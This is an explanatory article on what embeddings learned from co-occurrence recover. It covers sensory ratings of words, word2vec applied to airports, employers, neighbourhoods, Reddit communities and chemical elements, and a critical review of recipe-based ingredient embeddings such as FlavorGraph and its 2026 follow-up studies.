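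They then trained the model further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. The correlation rose above 0.8 on seven of the eleven sensory and motor scales, but only to 0.56 on taste. Wu and colleagues suggest that taste and smell improved least because most words have ratings near zero on those scales, which left the model little to learn from. The improvement on words without training ratings suggests that the model already had much of the relevant information, but its earlier ratings didn't reflect it. The extra training may have worked like fitting a probe, with the labels identifying which information to use.

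More recent models do better. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, touch, and taste or smell, the best model's correlation with people was only about 0.1 below the agreement between people. The models did much worse at listing whatever came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four types, such as sensory and social, and compared how often each type came up for each noun. No model's correlation with people exceeded about 0.38, while two groups of people would be expected to correlate at about 0.97. The three leading models examined in detail gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned feelings less often.

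Many of the newest models also learned from images, so their ratings don't show what text alone can teach. The scales measure only how much people experience something through each sense, so a model can correctly rate lemons as something people mainly taste without having learned that they are sour.

### Why some properties leave little trace

A property affects the vectors only if it changes the words around an item. In the four-word example with royalty and gender, a gender strength of 0.3 gave the words gender coordinates of ±0.56. A strength of 0.05 would give ±0.22, and an attribute with no effect on co-occurrence would give no direction. In real vectors, stronger patterns can crowd out a weak one.

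A property can affect which words people use even when they rarely state it. Few writers mention that fish are wet, but they often mention rivers, nets and swimming near the word "fish". This probably explains why the wetness axis worked so well for animals. An animal's loudness has less influence on what else people write about it, which may be why the loudness axis failed.

Writers also tend to leave out what everyone can see and mention exceptions instead, as with "male nurse". Counting colour words near "banana" could therefore suggest that bananas are green.

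Grand and colleagues suggest another reason, as a hypothesis to test, which is that speakers agree more on the words for some senses than for others. If ten people describe a smell with ten different words, each word occurs in fewer contexts, so its vector is noisier and has less influence on the vectors of other words. If people talk about a smell but never write about it, the vectors can't reflect it at all. Recipes may reveal more about taste than ordinary prose, because cooks choose ingredients partly for their flavour.

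### What text reveals about colour

The evidence on whether text can teach colour is mixed. Chlapanis and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues in which language models recovered, from text alone, some of the structure of human colour perception. Grand and colleagues cite studies of people born blind who had learned which colours are similar and how "look" differs from "glance".

A model could learn how colours relate to one another without learning the colours of particular objects. It could learn that orange lies between red and yellow because the words occur in overlapping contexts, but not learn the colour of a flamingo. The flamingo's colour is a separate fact about one kind of bird, so few other words help the model infer it.

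Researchers disagree about how much co-occurrence helps with facts like these. In a 2019 exchange about how blind people learn what animals look like, Kim, Elli and Bedny argued that language is useful but co-occurrence statistics are not, and that people can infer an animal's appearance from other things they know about it, such as what kind of animal it is. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan replied that the distribution of words is itself a source of visual knowledge.

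## What happens when the "words" are airports, employers or online communities?

Skip-gram processes words only as ID numbers, so a researcher can give the same software airport codes from plane tickets and get back a vector for each airport.

Airline tickets are in one way a cleaner test of the idea than text. Many people have written that Boston is on the east coast, and vectors learned from text may partly reflect those sentences. Tickets contain no statements about geography, so a west–east axis in airport vectors would have to come from patterns of travel.

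| Data | In place of the sentence | In place of the word | Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane tickets | One passenger's itinerary | Airport | The airports just before and after |
| Hotel bookings | One customer's bookings | Hotel | The bookings just before and after |
| Scientists' careers | One scientist's affiliations | Employer | The employers just before and after |
| City travel | One phone user's movements | Neighbourhood | Neighbourhoods visited shortly before or after |
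| Reddit comments | None | Online community | The users who comment there |
| Crystals | One crystal structure | Chemical element | The atoms bonded to it |

### Journeys and the gravity law

Murray, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised embedding of trajectories captures the latent structure of scientific migration*, ran standard word2vec software on three collections of journeys. The first had 308 million passenger itineraries between American airports. The second had customers' booking histories for about 1,000 hotels and similar places in Seoul. The third followed three million scientists who published under at least two affiliations between 2008 and 2019. Many scientists list several affiliations in the same year, so the researchers shuffled the order within each year on every pass through the data.

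Geographers often predict movement with the gravity law, which takes its name from Newton's. It makes the flow of people between two places proportional to the product of their populations and lets it fall with distance:

flow = C × population of i × population of j × f(distance),

where C is a constant and f is a function that decreases with distance. Skip-gram turns out to have the same form. Its best dot product for a pair is the PMI minus log k, as Levy and Goldberg showed, and rearranging that formula gives

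P(i, j) = k × P(i) × P(j) × e^(i·j).

Here P(i) and P(j) are the places' shares of all the pairs, which act as populations, and a higher dot product means a shorter distance. Suppose the data contain a million pairs, and one airport appears in 20,000 of them and another in 10,000. We would expect 200 pairs to join the two by chance. With five negative samples, a dot product of 0 corresponds to 1,000 pairs, and a dot product of −3 corresponds to 50.

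The gravity law predicts flows from known distances, while skip-gram starts with the flows and fits positions that would produce them. Murray and colleagues derive the match differently, from a bias that negative sampling introduces. It holds only if the program draws random contexts in proportion to their frequency, the vectors have enough coordinates, and each place has the same vector as a word and as a context.

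Real data don't quite meet the last condition. The researchers found that the two vectors for a place usually differ, which they attribute to noise, limited data and imperfect training. Another likely reason is that an airport never comes just before or after itself in an itinerary, which is similar to the explanation Goldberg and Levy suggested for words.

### How well the vectors explain movement

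To test the vectors, the researchers divided each flow by the two populations, took the logarithm and measured how much of the variation in the result each kind of distance explained. Distance in the embedding was 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors.

| Data | Places | Pairs with any flow (%) | R², embedding distance | R², geographical distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US flights | 744 | 76.4 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
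| Seoul accommodation | 1,004 | 62.5 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Scientists' employers | 6,580 | 4.2 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

The comparison favours the embedding, because it learned from the same flows it is then used to explain, while geographical distance is fixed in advance. The employers' vectors have 300 coordinates each, or about two million numbers in total, which is more than twice the number of employer pairs with any movement between them. The researchers also followed standard practice and left out pairs with no flow, so the last row does not cover the 96 per cent of employer pairs between which no scientist moved.

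Word2vec also beat other methods that learned from the flows, which is a fairer comparison. It did better than singular value decomposition, several network-based measures, and a method that fitted the gravity law directly. The last result counts slightly against the theory, because if word2vec works by fitting the gravity law, fitting the law directly should work about as well. Cosine similarity also explained real flows better than the dot product, although the derivation uses the dot product.

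In a more reassuring test, the researchers trained word2vec on artificial journeys that followed the gravity law exactly. Distances between the vectors correlated with the true distances at 0.94 or 0.80, depending on the distance measure.

Some of the differences between the embedding and the map make sense. Organisations in Quebec are closer to those in France (a cosine distance of 0.37) than to those in the United States (0.51). Malaysia is closer to Iraq and Pakistan than to neighbouring Thailand and Singapore. The University of Massachusetts Boston is closer to the other campuses of its own system than to the better-known universities in its city.

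### Axes of geography and prestige

Murray and colleagues made a geographical axis by subtracting the average vector of organisations in California from that of organisations in Massachusetts. American organisations' positions on this axis correlated with their longitudes (Spearman's ρ = 0.63). For government organisations alone, the correlation was only 0.30, perhaps because an agency with offices all over the country has just one set of coordinates in the data.

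The prestige axis runs from five universities at the bottom of the *Times Higher Education* ranking to the top five. The researchers matched the two groups by region so that the axis wouldn't also measure geography. Across 145 American universities, positions on the axis correlated with the *Times* ranking at ρ = 0.73. For comparison, the *Times* ranking and a citation-based ranking correlate at 0.87. With a single university at each end, the axis's correlation with the *Times* ranking fell to 0.46, which fits the earlier finding that one pair of words defines an axis poorly.

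A simple baseline, ranking universities by the total number of moves that connect them to other organisations, also gives a ρ of 0.73. The axis may therefore reflect how well connected a university is as much as how prestigious it is, although the two are hard to separate when prestigious universities attract people from everywhere. The embedding has the advantage of also scoring hospitals, institutes and small colleges that no ranking covers, and these scores correlate with how often other researchers cite each organisation's work.

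The method also works for things that have no physical location. *Understanding scholar-trajectories across scientific periodicals* treats the sequence of journals in which a scholar publishes as a sentence, which gives a distance between journals.

### Barriers inside cities

Weng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distance*, applied the method to the movements of 25.4 million phones and other devices in 11 American metropolitan areas. The "words" were census block groups, which are small neighbourhoods. In Boston, distance in the embedding explained 61 per cent of the variation in flows, compared with 33 per cent for straight-line distance. The embedding also did better in the other ten areas.

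To look for barriers, the researchers then fitted a curve that predicts embedding distance from physical distance. They counted two neighbourhoods within 20 km of each other as having a barrier between them if their embedding distance was far above the prediction. Somerville and central Boston, for example, are close on the map but far apart in the embedding.

This step uses no axis or seed pair. The labels are used afterwards, in a regression that predicts which pairs of neighbourhoods have barriers between them. The best predictors were the shops and other venues in and between the two neighbourhoods, followed by county borders. Differences in income, race and use of public transport also mattered. Highways, railways, parks and rivers mattered least. Highways were associated with barriers over short distances but with easier movement over long ones.

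"Barrier" may be too strong a word for some of these gaps. One main finding is that people are less likely to travel between two neighbourhoods if there are many shops, colleges or sports venues on the way, but someone who stops at a closer shop hasn't met an obstacle. The embedding shows that people don't make the trip, but not whether they would like to make it.

### Communities with the same members

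Reddit is a discussion site made up of thousands of communities, each about one topic, with names that start with "r/". Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, embedded 10,006 of them using 5.1 billion comments by 34.7 million users. They ignored the text of the comments and turned each comment into one pair, with the community as the word and the user as its context. They trained on these pairs using skip-gram with negative sampling, in a version of word2vec modified to accept any list of pairs.

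Two communities get similar vectors if the same people comment in both, or if their users are active in similar sets of other communities. Waller and Anderson give the example of r/trucks and r/golf, which could be fairly close without sharing any users if both shared many users with r/AskMen.

They chose the training settings whose vectors best solved analogies between communities, such as university to city or team to sport. The final vectors solved 72 per cent of the 4,392 analogies exactly. Because they chose the settings to maximise this score, it is weaker evidence than a score on new analogies would be.

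For each axis, the researchers picked a seed pair of communities that differ mainly in the property of interest. A program then paired every community with each of its ten nearest neighbours, making about 100,000 pairs, and selected nine whose differences pointed in nearly the same direction as the seed pair's. For the partisan axis, one of these was r/askhillarysupporters and r/AskTrumpSupporters. The final axis is the average of the ten differences.

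This method needs only one hand-picked pair, the seed, whereas the standard gender axis for words uses ten. It can't correct a badly chosen seed, though, because the program selects the other nine pairs for their similarity to the seed. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure with different seeds and compared the results with outside information.

| Axis | Seed pair | Outside check | Correlation with outside check | Correlation with axis from other seeds |
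|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | r/AskMen, r/AskWomen | Share of women in an occupation, for communities about occupations | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Age | r/teenagers, r/RedditForGrownups | Whether a community is for a university or for its city | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Partisanship | r/democrats, r/Conservative | Whether a community's description is left-wing or right-wing | 0.92 | 0.55 |

The gender result is the most convincing because it tests the order of occupations along the whole scale. The other two outside checks each compare only two groups, so they show that the axis separates left from right, or students from everybody else, but not that it orders communities correctly within each group. A graded test of the partisan axis compared the scores of communities for American cities with those cities' 2016 presidential vote. The correlation was only about 0.4.

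The second partisan axis used r/hillaryclinton and r/The_Donald as seeds. Waller and Anderson attribute the low agreement of 0.55 to Donald Trump's online supporters behaving differently from traditional Republicans. If they are right, the two axes measure different things that are both called partisanship, which is the general problem with axes that a researcher supplies.

The axes also don't always match their offline counterparts. On Reddit, communities that score as older lean left and younger ones lean right, the reverse of the 2016 election, in which younger voters favoured Hillary Clinton and older ones favoured Trump. Waller and Anderson warn that a community's score measures its social associations, not the identity of its members.

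A score in the middle of an axis can mean that an item is balanced between the two ends or that the property doesn't apply to it. To tell these apart, the researchers added the vectors in each seed pair instead of subtracting them, which gives a second axis for how political a community is. Both r/progressive and r/LesbianGamers are well to the left on the first axis, but only r/progressive scores high on the second. The same method would also be useful for words.

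### Elements and the compounds they form

The data in all these examples come from people's choices, so chemical compounds are a useful contrast. *Atom2Vec* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018) used only the formulas of about 60,000 known inorganic compounds. Bismuth selenide, Bi₂Se₃, gives two pairs of an element and its context. Bismuth's context is "two of this atom with three of selenium", and selenium's is "three of this atom with two of bismuth". The pairs from all the compounds form a table of 85 elements by 54,032 contexts.

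Despite its name, the main version of Atom2Vec uses singular value decomposition rather than skip-gram. It rescales the table and compresses it, much as latent semantic analysis does with word counts. The researchers also tried learning vectors by making real compounds more probable than others, but those vectors were worse, probably because the model of how atoms combine was too simple.

Clustering the compressed vectors brought together the alkali metals, such as sodium and potassium, and did the same for the halogens, such as chlorine. Elements from the middle of the periodic table formed one larger cluster. The third principal component had what the researchers call a "moderate resemblance" to valence, which is roughly the number of bonds an element tends to form. This is the only direction in this section that nobody defined with seeds, although somebody still had to recognise it as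 valence.

*Distributed Representations of Atoms and Materials for Machine Learning* (Antunes, Grau-Crespo and Butler, 2021) applies skip-gram to atoms. Its program, SkipAtom, takes crystal structures from a database and learns to predict which elements are bonded to a given element. Rare elements get poor vectors, so an optional last step moves each vector towards those of elements with a similar position in the periodic table and a similar electronegativity, the strength with which an atom attracts electrons. Vectors adjusted this way are not evidence that training discovered the periodic table, because the researchers used some of the table's information to adjust them.

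Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, also found an arrangement like the periodic table, but they trained skip-gram on text from 3.3 million abstracts of scientific papers. The result shows that chemists' writing reflects their knowledge of the periodic table, but not that the combinations of elements are enough to produce this arrangement.

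Training on text puts words such as "thermoelectric" in the same space as the materials, which training on formulas can't do. (A thermoelectric material turns heat into electricity.) The researchers trained on abstracts published before various cut-off years and listed the 50 materials closest to "thermoelectric" that nobody had yet studied for this use. Within five years, scientists were on average eight times as likely to have studied one of these as a random unstudied material. Being studied doesn't mean a material works, but for 83 materials with laboratory measurements, the ranking by the vectors also correlated with the highest measured power factor, a component of thermoelectric performance (ρ = 0.59).

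### When co-occurrence gives back distances

Hashimoto, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2015), in *Word, graph and manifold embedding from Markov processes*, worked out a case in which embeddings provably recover the hidden layout of the items. Suppose each item has a fixed position x, and a walker steps from item to item, choosing nearby ones more often. The probability of a step from i to j is proportional to e^(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ sets how far the walker tends to go. After a long enough walk,

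−log(share of steps from i that go to j) = d²/σ² + a constant for i.

If three towns sit at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and σ is 1, the walker goes from the first town to the second about 20 times as often as to the third. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, which is the difference between the squared distances, 4 and 1. Counting the walker's steps therefore gives the distances, up to the constant.

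Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the true positions are a best solution for GloVe and for the original form of word2vec, which doesn't use negative sampling. With negative sampling, the proof also requires a link between the length of each item's position vector and its frequency. They extended the result to curved surfaces too. If the walker moves at random between neighbouring points, the counts still recover distances along the surface, provided there are enough points and each step is short.

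They tested this on 4,000 images of handwritten digits. They linked each image to the 20 most similar ones and took ten random walks of 200 steps from each image, producing 40,000 "sentences" whose words were images. With vectors from singular value decomposition, 68 per cent of an image's five nearest neighbours showed the same digit, compared with 48 per cent for ordinary principal components of the images. The best method, which was designed to separate groups like these, scored 91 per cent.

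The theorem recovers distances, which don't single out any direction, so researchers still have to choose examples to define one. Murray's team needed California and Massachusetts to define an east-west direction, and Waller and Anderson needed r/AskMen and r/AskWomen to define a gender direction.

The theorem also requires items to occur together because they are close. Journeys roughly meet this requirement, since people mostly go to places that are near in distance, language or status. But Weng and colleagues found fewer barriers between neighbourhoods with different kinds of venues, because people travel to find what their own neighbourhood lacks.

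Chemical compounds break the assumption that things found together are alike. Sodium combines with chlorine because the two are unlike, and it resembles potassium because both combine with chlorine. A layout that puts frequent partners close together would place sodium next to chlorine, far from where a chemist would put it. Separate word and context vectors avoid this, because sodium's word vector can be close to potassium's while both match chlorine's context vector. Closeness between word vectors then means that two elements can replace each other, not that they combine. For airports, closeness mostly means that people fly between them, and for ingredients it could mean that they can replace each other or that they are used together.

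## What do embeddings of food ingredients recover?

Cooks choose ingredients partly for taste, so vectors trained on recipes could contain information about taste that ordinary prose lacks. Altosaar's *food2vec* (2017) treated each recipe as a sentence and the rest of the recipe as each ingredient's context. It used 95,896 recipes to learn a vector of 100 numbers for each of 2,087 ingredients. On a two-dimensional map of the vectors, ingredients from Asia formed one group, and ingredients common in European and North American cooking formed another.

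The analogies were less convincing. "Egg is to bacon as orange juice is to coffee" makes some sense because all four are breakfast items, but it's hard to say what would make "South Asian is to rice as Southern European is to thyme" right or wrong. Altosaar also found food analogies less intuitive than the king and queen analogy. Nobody can score them without agreed answers, so they are little evidence either way.

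*Foodpairing and Embeddings*, an online essay by a co-founder of a Copenhagen start-up, describes a similar experiment with word2vec and about two million English recipes. White sugar, brown sugar, honey, coconut sugar, agave nectar, stevia and dates formed a neat line on the plot. The essayist first thought the line ran from most to least sweet, then wondered if it reflected how healthy people think each one is. The first reading doesn't fit stevia, which is far sweeter than sugar but sits near the other end.

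### Recipes plus flavour molecules

*FlavorGraph* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combines recipes with chemistry in a network of 6,653 ingredients, 1,561 flavour molecules and 84 drug-like compounds. The 111,355 links between ingredients come from a million recipes, and each is weighted by normalised PMI. This is the PMI of the two ingredients divided by the negative logarithm of the share of recipes that contain both. The result is −1 for ingredients that never appear together, 0 for ingredients that appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for ingredients that only ever appear together. If 20,000 of a million recipes contain basil, 10,000 contain oregano and 2,000 contain both, the two herbs appear together ten times as often as chance predicts, so their PMI is log 10, or 2.30. Dividing by −log 0.002, or 6.21, gives 0.37.

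Another 35,440 links, based on FlavorDB, a database of the molecules found in foods, join ingredients to flavour molecules. A program takes random walks of up to 50 steps along the links, and skip-gram treats each walk as a sentence. One walk might go from hexyl acetate, a fruity-smelling molecule, to apple, apple pie filling, cinnamon and then another molecule. An extra component trains the vectors to predict the chemical structure of each molecule.

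Only 416 of the ingredients have links to flavour molecules. Park and colleagues therefore designed the walks to pass chemical information through these 416 to the other 6,237. Apple pie filling is not linked to any molecule, but it appears close to hexyl acetate in the walk above.

FlavorGraph grouped 416 ingredients by their vectors, without using labels, and compared the groups with nine food categories, such as dairy and seafood. The score, normalised mutual information, runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. FlavorGraph's vectors scored 0.309, plain lists of each ingredient's molecules scored 0.272, random vectors scored 0.111, and skip-gram vectors trained on the recipes alone scored 0.079. The low skip-gram score is weak evidence that recipes reveal nothing about food categories, because the categories come from the same database as the molecules, which favours the chemical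 methods.

### Merging 138 kinds of beef

In their April 2026 study, Radzikowski and Chen, of the food-technology company Kaikaku, looked for further properties in FlavorGraph's existing vectors. They first had to clean the ingredient list, which included aluminium foil, bleach and bird seed, as well as the 138 entries for beef. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash simplified the names, removed non-ingredients and merged variants, which cut the list to about 1,400. A person then checked every entry, leaving 1,032. The vector for each merged ingredient is the average of its variants' vectors.

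The beef variants are barely more similar to each other than random ingredients are. Pairs of beef entries in the original list have an average cosine of 0.29, compared with 0.28 for random pairs. If the vectors have equal lengths and beef entries resemble other ingredients about as much as any entry does, a component shared by all ingredients accounts for roughly 95 per cent of the merged beef vector's squared length.

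Radzikowski and Chen treat this scatter as noise. Some of it is probably real information, since cooks use minced beef and tenderloin in different dishes. But merging stops beef from counting 138 times in every statistic while cumin counts once.

Merging ingredients also raised most of the correlations, though part of the gain may not be real. Fitting an axis and scoring it on the same items inflates the score, and the inflation is larger when there are fewer items. The correlation with climate, for example, rose from 0.42 to 0.57 after merging, but cross-validation on the merged list gives 0.48. More than half of that gain could therefore be inflation.

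### Taste, texture and climate

To build most of the axes, the researchers had a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate every ingredient on scales such as sweetness, from "none" to "very high". Each axis runs from the average vector of the lowest-rated ingredients to that of the highest-rated ones. For nutrients, they used laboratory measurements from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) instead, and ran the axis from the bottom third of ingredients to the top third. The table gives Spearman's ρ between the ingredients' positions on each axis and their ratings or measurements.

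| Property | Ingredients | ρ, same ingredients | ρ, cross-validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chilli heat | 57 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Climate, tropical to subarctic | 509 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Umami | 1,032 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Thickness of liquids | 285 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Saltiness | 1,032 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Sweetness | 1,032 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Degree of processing | 1,032 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Bitterness | 1,032 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
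| Sourness | 1,032 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Protein (measured) | 712 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Carbohydrates (measured) | 712 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Energy (measured) | 712 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Fibre (measured) | 670 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Fat (measured) | 712 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Chilli heat scores 0.76 on the ingredients that defined its axis, the highest score, but only 0.20 on held-out ingredients, one of the lowest. The 0.76 means very little, because an axis built from 57 ingredients can fit even random labels well. The 0.20 is also unreliable, because each held-out group had only about six ingredients. Its standard deviation across groups was 0.43, close to the 0.45 expected from unrelated rankings of six items. Radzikowski and Chen suggest that the true value lies between 0.20 and 0.76, but the data don't rule out zero.

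The larger samples are more convincing, and most of their scores fell by only 0.02 to 0.10 in cross-validation. A ρ of 0.4 is still modest. If both quantities follow bell curves, the axis puts about 64 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Sourness and bitterness have no graded axis. The researchers then had Gemini answer a yes-or-no question about each ingredient, such as whether it is notably sour, and drew an axis between the two groups' averages. In cross-validation, Cohen's d was 0.58 for both tastes, so a random sour ingredient lies further along the sourness axis than a random ingredient that isn't sour about 66 per cent of the time. They conclude that the vectors encode these two tastes as yes or no rather than by degree.

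Another possible explanation is that the sourest ingredients belong to different kinds of dishes. Lemon often goes into desserts and vinegar into pickles and dressings, so the average of their embeddings may lie between these groups of dishes and give a poor direction. Yes-or-no axes for texture did somewhat better, with a cross-validated d from 0.60 for chewiness to 1.00 for moisture.

Radzikowski and Chen count at least fifteen dimensions, but many of them overlap. The umami and salty axes have a cosine of 0.60, and the sweet axis has negative cosines with both (−0.45 and −0.42). When the researchers removed whatever the other four taste axes could predict, umami's correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.15 and sweetness's from 0.39 to 0.28. Much of what the taste axes measure is therefore a single division between sweet and savoury cooking.

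### Cuisine and food groups

Gemini tagged ingredients by cuisine only if they clearly signal a tradition, such as miso or garam masala, and left chicken, garlic and rice untagged. On average over seven regions, 43 per cent of a tagged savoury ingredient's ten nearest neighbours had the same tag. The share was 59 per cent for South Asian ingredients and 22 per cent for those from Northern Europe and North America.

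Merging roughly doubled the average, from 22 per cent in a same-sized sample of the original list. But relative to chance, the average fell from 7.0 times the chance level to 6.2 times. Tagged ingredients make up a larger share of the merged list, so neighbours match more often by chance.

The climate axis probably comes largely from cuisine. Coconut and lemongrass lie towards the tropical end, and rye, barley and dill towards the cold end. The average vectors of South Asian, Latin American and Southeast Asian ingredients also point towards the tropical end. Recipes don't state the latitude where lemongrass grows, but Thai dishes use it with other tropical ingredients. As with the word vectors for cities, the axis may separate regions without ordering the items within them.

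The nutrient results are the best evidence in this study, because the values came from laboratories and Gemini only helped match ingredient names to database entries. Radzikowski and Chen suggest that an ingredient's nutrients influence its role in a dish. High-protein ingredients are often the centrepiece, cooks fry in fats, and starches make up the base. That role then determines which other ingredients appear, so it acts as the latent variable.

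Knowing only an ingredient's food group, such as meat, fruit or grain, could also predict its protein quite well, just as a list of countries predicts latitude better than any language model. The published correlations combine differences between food groups with differences within them. A stricter test would check whether the axis ranks meats correctly by fat content, or beans by protein. It could also leave out whole food groups when fitting the axis, as Barenholtz left out continents.

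### Does the sweetness come only from recipes?

FlavorGraph's vectors draw on both recipes and molecules, so an axis could come from either. Radzikowski and Chen write in their abstract that sweetness and saltiness "arise entirely from recipe co-occurrence". Their main argument is that sucrose, glucose, fructose and sodium are not among the 1,561 flavour molecules. They also compared the 308 merged ingredients that have molecule links with the other 724. The table shows how well each axis matched measured contents in the two groups.

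| Measured content | ρ, with molecule links | ρ, without | Related molecules in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugars | 0.46 | 0.37 | None |
| Glutamic acid (umami) | 0.31 | 0.19 | Glutamic acid |
| Protein | 0.47 | 0.48 | 12 amino acids |
| Fat | 0.51 | 0.40 | 35 fatty acids |

Sugar content correlates with the sweet axis in both groups even though the network contains no sugar, so they conclude that the correlation must come from recipes. Where the network contains a related molecule and the linked group scores higher, as with glutamic acid and fat, they infer that chemistry contributes.

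The argument has gaps because molecules other than sugars can also be clues to sweetness. Most of the flavour molecules are aromas, and sweet foods share many of them. In Park and colleagues' data, apple and strawberry have 189 molecules in common. Two ingredients in the same food category share 32 per cent of their combined molecules on average, compared with 17 per cent for ingredients in different categories. Links through shared molecules could therefore bring fruits, which are sweet, close together in the embedding. FlavorDB also draws on SuperSweet, a database of sweet substances, so the network may include some sweet-tasting molecules besides the three sugars.

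The ingredients without links aren't a chemistry-free control group either, since Park and colleagues designed the walks to carry chemical information to them. The gap between the groups for sugars, 0.09, is nearly as large as the gaps for fat (0.10) and glutamic acid (0.12). If those two gaps are evidence that chemistry contributes, so is the gap for sugars. None of the four gaps is statistically significant by a standard test for comparing correlations, so the comparison can't distinguish the sources well. The comparison also omits sodium.

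The sweet axis may still come mainly from recipes, and Radzikowski and Chen use the weaker word "primarily" in the paper's limitations. Showing that recipes are the main source requires vectors from a network without molecules.

### The same recipes with and without chemistry

Radzikowski and Chen trained such vectors for their May 2026 study, using 4.14 million recipes from 11 collections. One English collection supplies 54 per cent of the recipes and one Chinese collection 37 per cent. Anthropic's language model Claude translated the foreign ingredient names and helped reduce about 200,000 distinct names to 1,790 ingredients. The resulting network has 203,508 links between ingredients that appear together more often than expected by chance, plus links from 523 ingredients to their flavour molecules.

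They trained three models on this material with the same window, training settings and number of coordinates, but with different rules for the random walks.

- The recipe-only model, Epicure-Cooc, steps only between ingredients that appear together in recipes.
- The chemistry-guided model, Epicure-Chem, uses walks that pass through flavour molecules.
- The blended model, Epicure-Core, uses the molecule walks and also many direct steps between ingredients.

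The chemistry-guided model still depends on recipes. The other 1,267 ingredients have no linked molecules, so a walk can reach them only along a recipe link, and such walks supply most of this model's training pairs. The recipe-only model contains no chemical information, so it is the cleaner test. Its walks also differ from the recipes, because skip-gram treats ingredients several steps apart as contexts of each other, even if no recipe contains both.

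The table gives the average cross-validated scores.

| What the axes predict | Recipe-only | Blended | Chemistry-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 aroma categories, such as citrus (ρ) | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 5 basic tastes (ρ) | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 8 nutrient measures (ρ) | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 8 cuisine regions (Cohen's d) | 2.43 | 2.70 | 3.07 |

Recipes alone give rough axes of taste and nutrition, as the earlier study claimed, but the chemistry-guided vectors do better on all 27 tastes, aromas and nutrients. The improvement on aromas is partly a result of the method, since the network sorts molecules into the same categories. The network did not include tastes or nutrients, but those axes improved too, and Radzikowski and Chen conclude that shared aroma molecules help to organise ingredients more generally.

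That is plausible, because a food's aroma is a clue to what kind of food it is. But the different walks also change how often each recipe link enters training and how far apart two ingredients can be and still count as contexts. The walk design is a serious alternative explanation because the chemistry-guided model also separates cuisines best, even though molecules have no obvious connection with cuisine. Retraining with the molecule links shuffled among the ingredients would help to distinguish the two explanations.

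A Cohen's d of 2.43 is very large. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, it means a randomly chosen ingredient from a region lies further along that region's axis than an ingredient from elsewhere about 96 per cent of the time. However, the test covers only 986 ingredients that Claude judged distinctive of a cuisine, and leaves out universal ones such as salt and onion. Most of the Chinese recipes also come from a single collection, so an axis for East Asian food may partly separate one website's ingredient names from another's. The source of the recipes can't explain all of the grouping by cuisine, because FlavorGraph's vectors came from a mostly English collection and still showed it.

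All three models also grouped ingredients by food type. The recipe-only model scored 0.205 on normalised mutual information with 17 food groups, so the 0.079 that Park and colleagues reported for recipe vectors probably reflects their particular vectors and test. The scores for cuisine were about twice as high, at 0.43 to 0.46. Radzikowski and Chen conclude that culture shapes ingredient combinations more cleanly than nutrition does, but the comparison is weak because the cuisine score uses a different version of the measure and covers only the distinctive ingredients.

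### Patterns found without labels

The researchers also ran independent component analysis on each set of vectors. They first removed the differences between food groups, which would probably have dominated the result. They repeated the analysis with ten random starting points and kept only the directions that recurred, which left 20 per model.

The abstract calls these 20 directions interpretable, but Radzikowski and Chen say later that the interpretable content is in smaller groups of ingredients along each one. For example, the highest-scoring ingredients on one direction in the recipe-only model fall into five separate families of cuisines. Radzikowski and Chen found such groups by dividing the top quarter of ingredients on each direction into three to seven clusters. Claude then gave the clusters names such as "Sweet baking and dessert ingredients" and "South Asian whole spice blends".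 As with Musil and Mareček's components, the stability doesn't show that retrained vectors would give the same directions.

To show that the clusters are tight, the paper compares the average cosine between an ingredient and the mean of its cluster, 0.61 in the recipe-only model, with the average cosine between two random ingredients, 0.10. This comparison exaggerates the tightness, because a cluster's mean includes each of its members and averages out their differences. Even 100 random ingredients from this model would have an average cosine of about 0.33 with their own mean. The real clusters exceed that by about 0.28, roughly half the reported margin of 0.51.

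Radzikowski and Chen also use directions to search for ingredients, much as analogy questions use king − man + woman. They rotate an ingredient's vector towards a target by a chosen angle θ:

new vector = cos θ × ingredient + sin θ × target,

where both vectors have length 1 and the target keeps only its part at right angles to the ingredient. Rotating rice 30 degrees towards South Asian cuisine in the recipe-only model brings up curry leaf and several kinds of dal. At 60 degrees, the cosine with the original ingredient falls to 0.5 and the target mostly determines the answer. Rotating chicken and beef that far towards Mexican food in the blended model gives the same five ingredients: corn tortilla, salsa, Monterey Jack cheese, flour tortilla and tortilla. These examples show that the target direction points to Mexican food, but provide little evidence that the search adapts to the starting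 ingredient.

### Labels from language models and checks by outsiders

In the May study, Claude matched ingredients to the databases and tagged cuisines. According to the paper's declaration on AI use, it also produced the sensory scores that served as the correct answers. The average of 0.32 for basic tastes therefore seems to measure agreement with Claude, not with people who tasted the food. Claude probably rates honey and lemon correctly, but its training text presumably includes recipes and food writing, so it may make some of the same errors as the vectors. The nutrient figure of 0.41 is more reliable because its correct answers come from USDA data.

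Claude's choices in merging names determined what counted as one ingredient, and so which co-occurrences the program counted together. If it merged ingredients partly because they taste alike, the network would contain some information about taste before training began. The researchers did check the models' output with rules or human review.

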